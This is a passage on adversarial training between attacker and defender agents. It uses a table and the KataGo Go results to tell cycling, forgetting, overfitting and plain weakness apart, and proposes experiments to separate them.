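| Problem | Old attacks during training | New attack on older checkpoints | Likely remedy |
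|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Stop working, then work again in a regular order | Works on some and fails on others, in repeating bands | Damping, or a mixture |
| Forgetting | Work again after they leave the training data | Fails on checkpoints that had learned to resist it | Keep old attacks in the data |
| Overfitting to one attacker | Stay blocked, but variations work | Usually works | Train against more varied attackers |
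| Plain weakness | Stay blocked if the defender learned them | Works on nearly all | Train on the missing situations |

The Go results fit overfitting and plain weakness better than cycling. The defenders kept beating old attackers but lost to variations, and the final attacker beat all the earlier defenders. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that rings of stones are rare in self-play but come in very many forms. The program therefore has many separate flaws, and each attacker finds one or two.

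Forgetting is harder to separate from cycling because it can cause a cycle, for example when a defender loses its resistance to attack A while learning to resist attack B. To test for forgetting, the developer can freeze the attacker on B and continue to train the defender. If A starts working again, the defender can forget how to resist it even when the attacker doesn't change. To establish a cycle, the developer must also show that an attacker that is still learning returns to A, and that the defender's renewed resistance to A drives the attacker back to B.

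The timing of the swings can provide further evidence of cycling. In matching pennies, the two players' habits peak a quarter of a cycle apart, so a developer could track how often the attacker uses A and how well the defender resists it, and look for a similar lag. Halving both players' learning rates makes a cycle take about twice as many updates. If the system is instead forgetting because old games drop out of a fixed store of training data, the timing should depend on the size of that store. Swings that die away under a stronger pull towards a reference strategy also point to cycling, provided that the pull hasn't simply stopped the players from learning.
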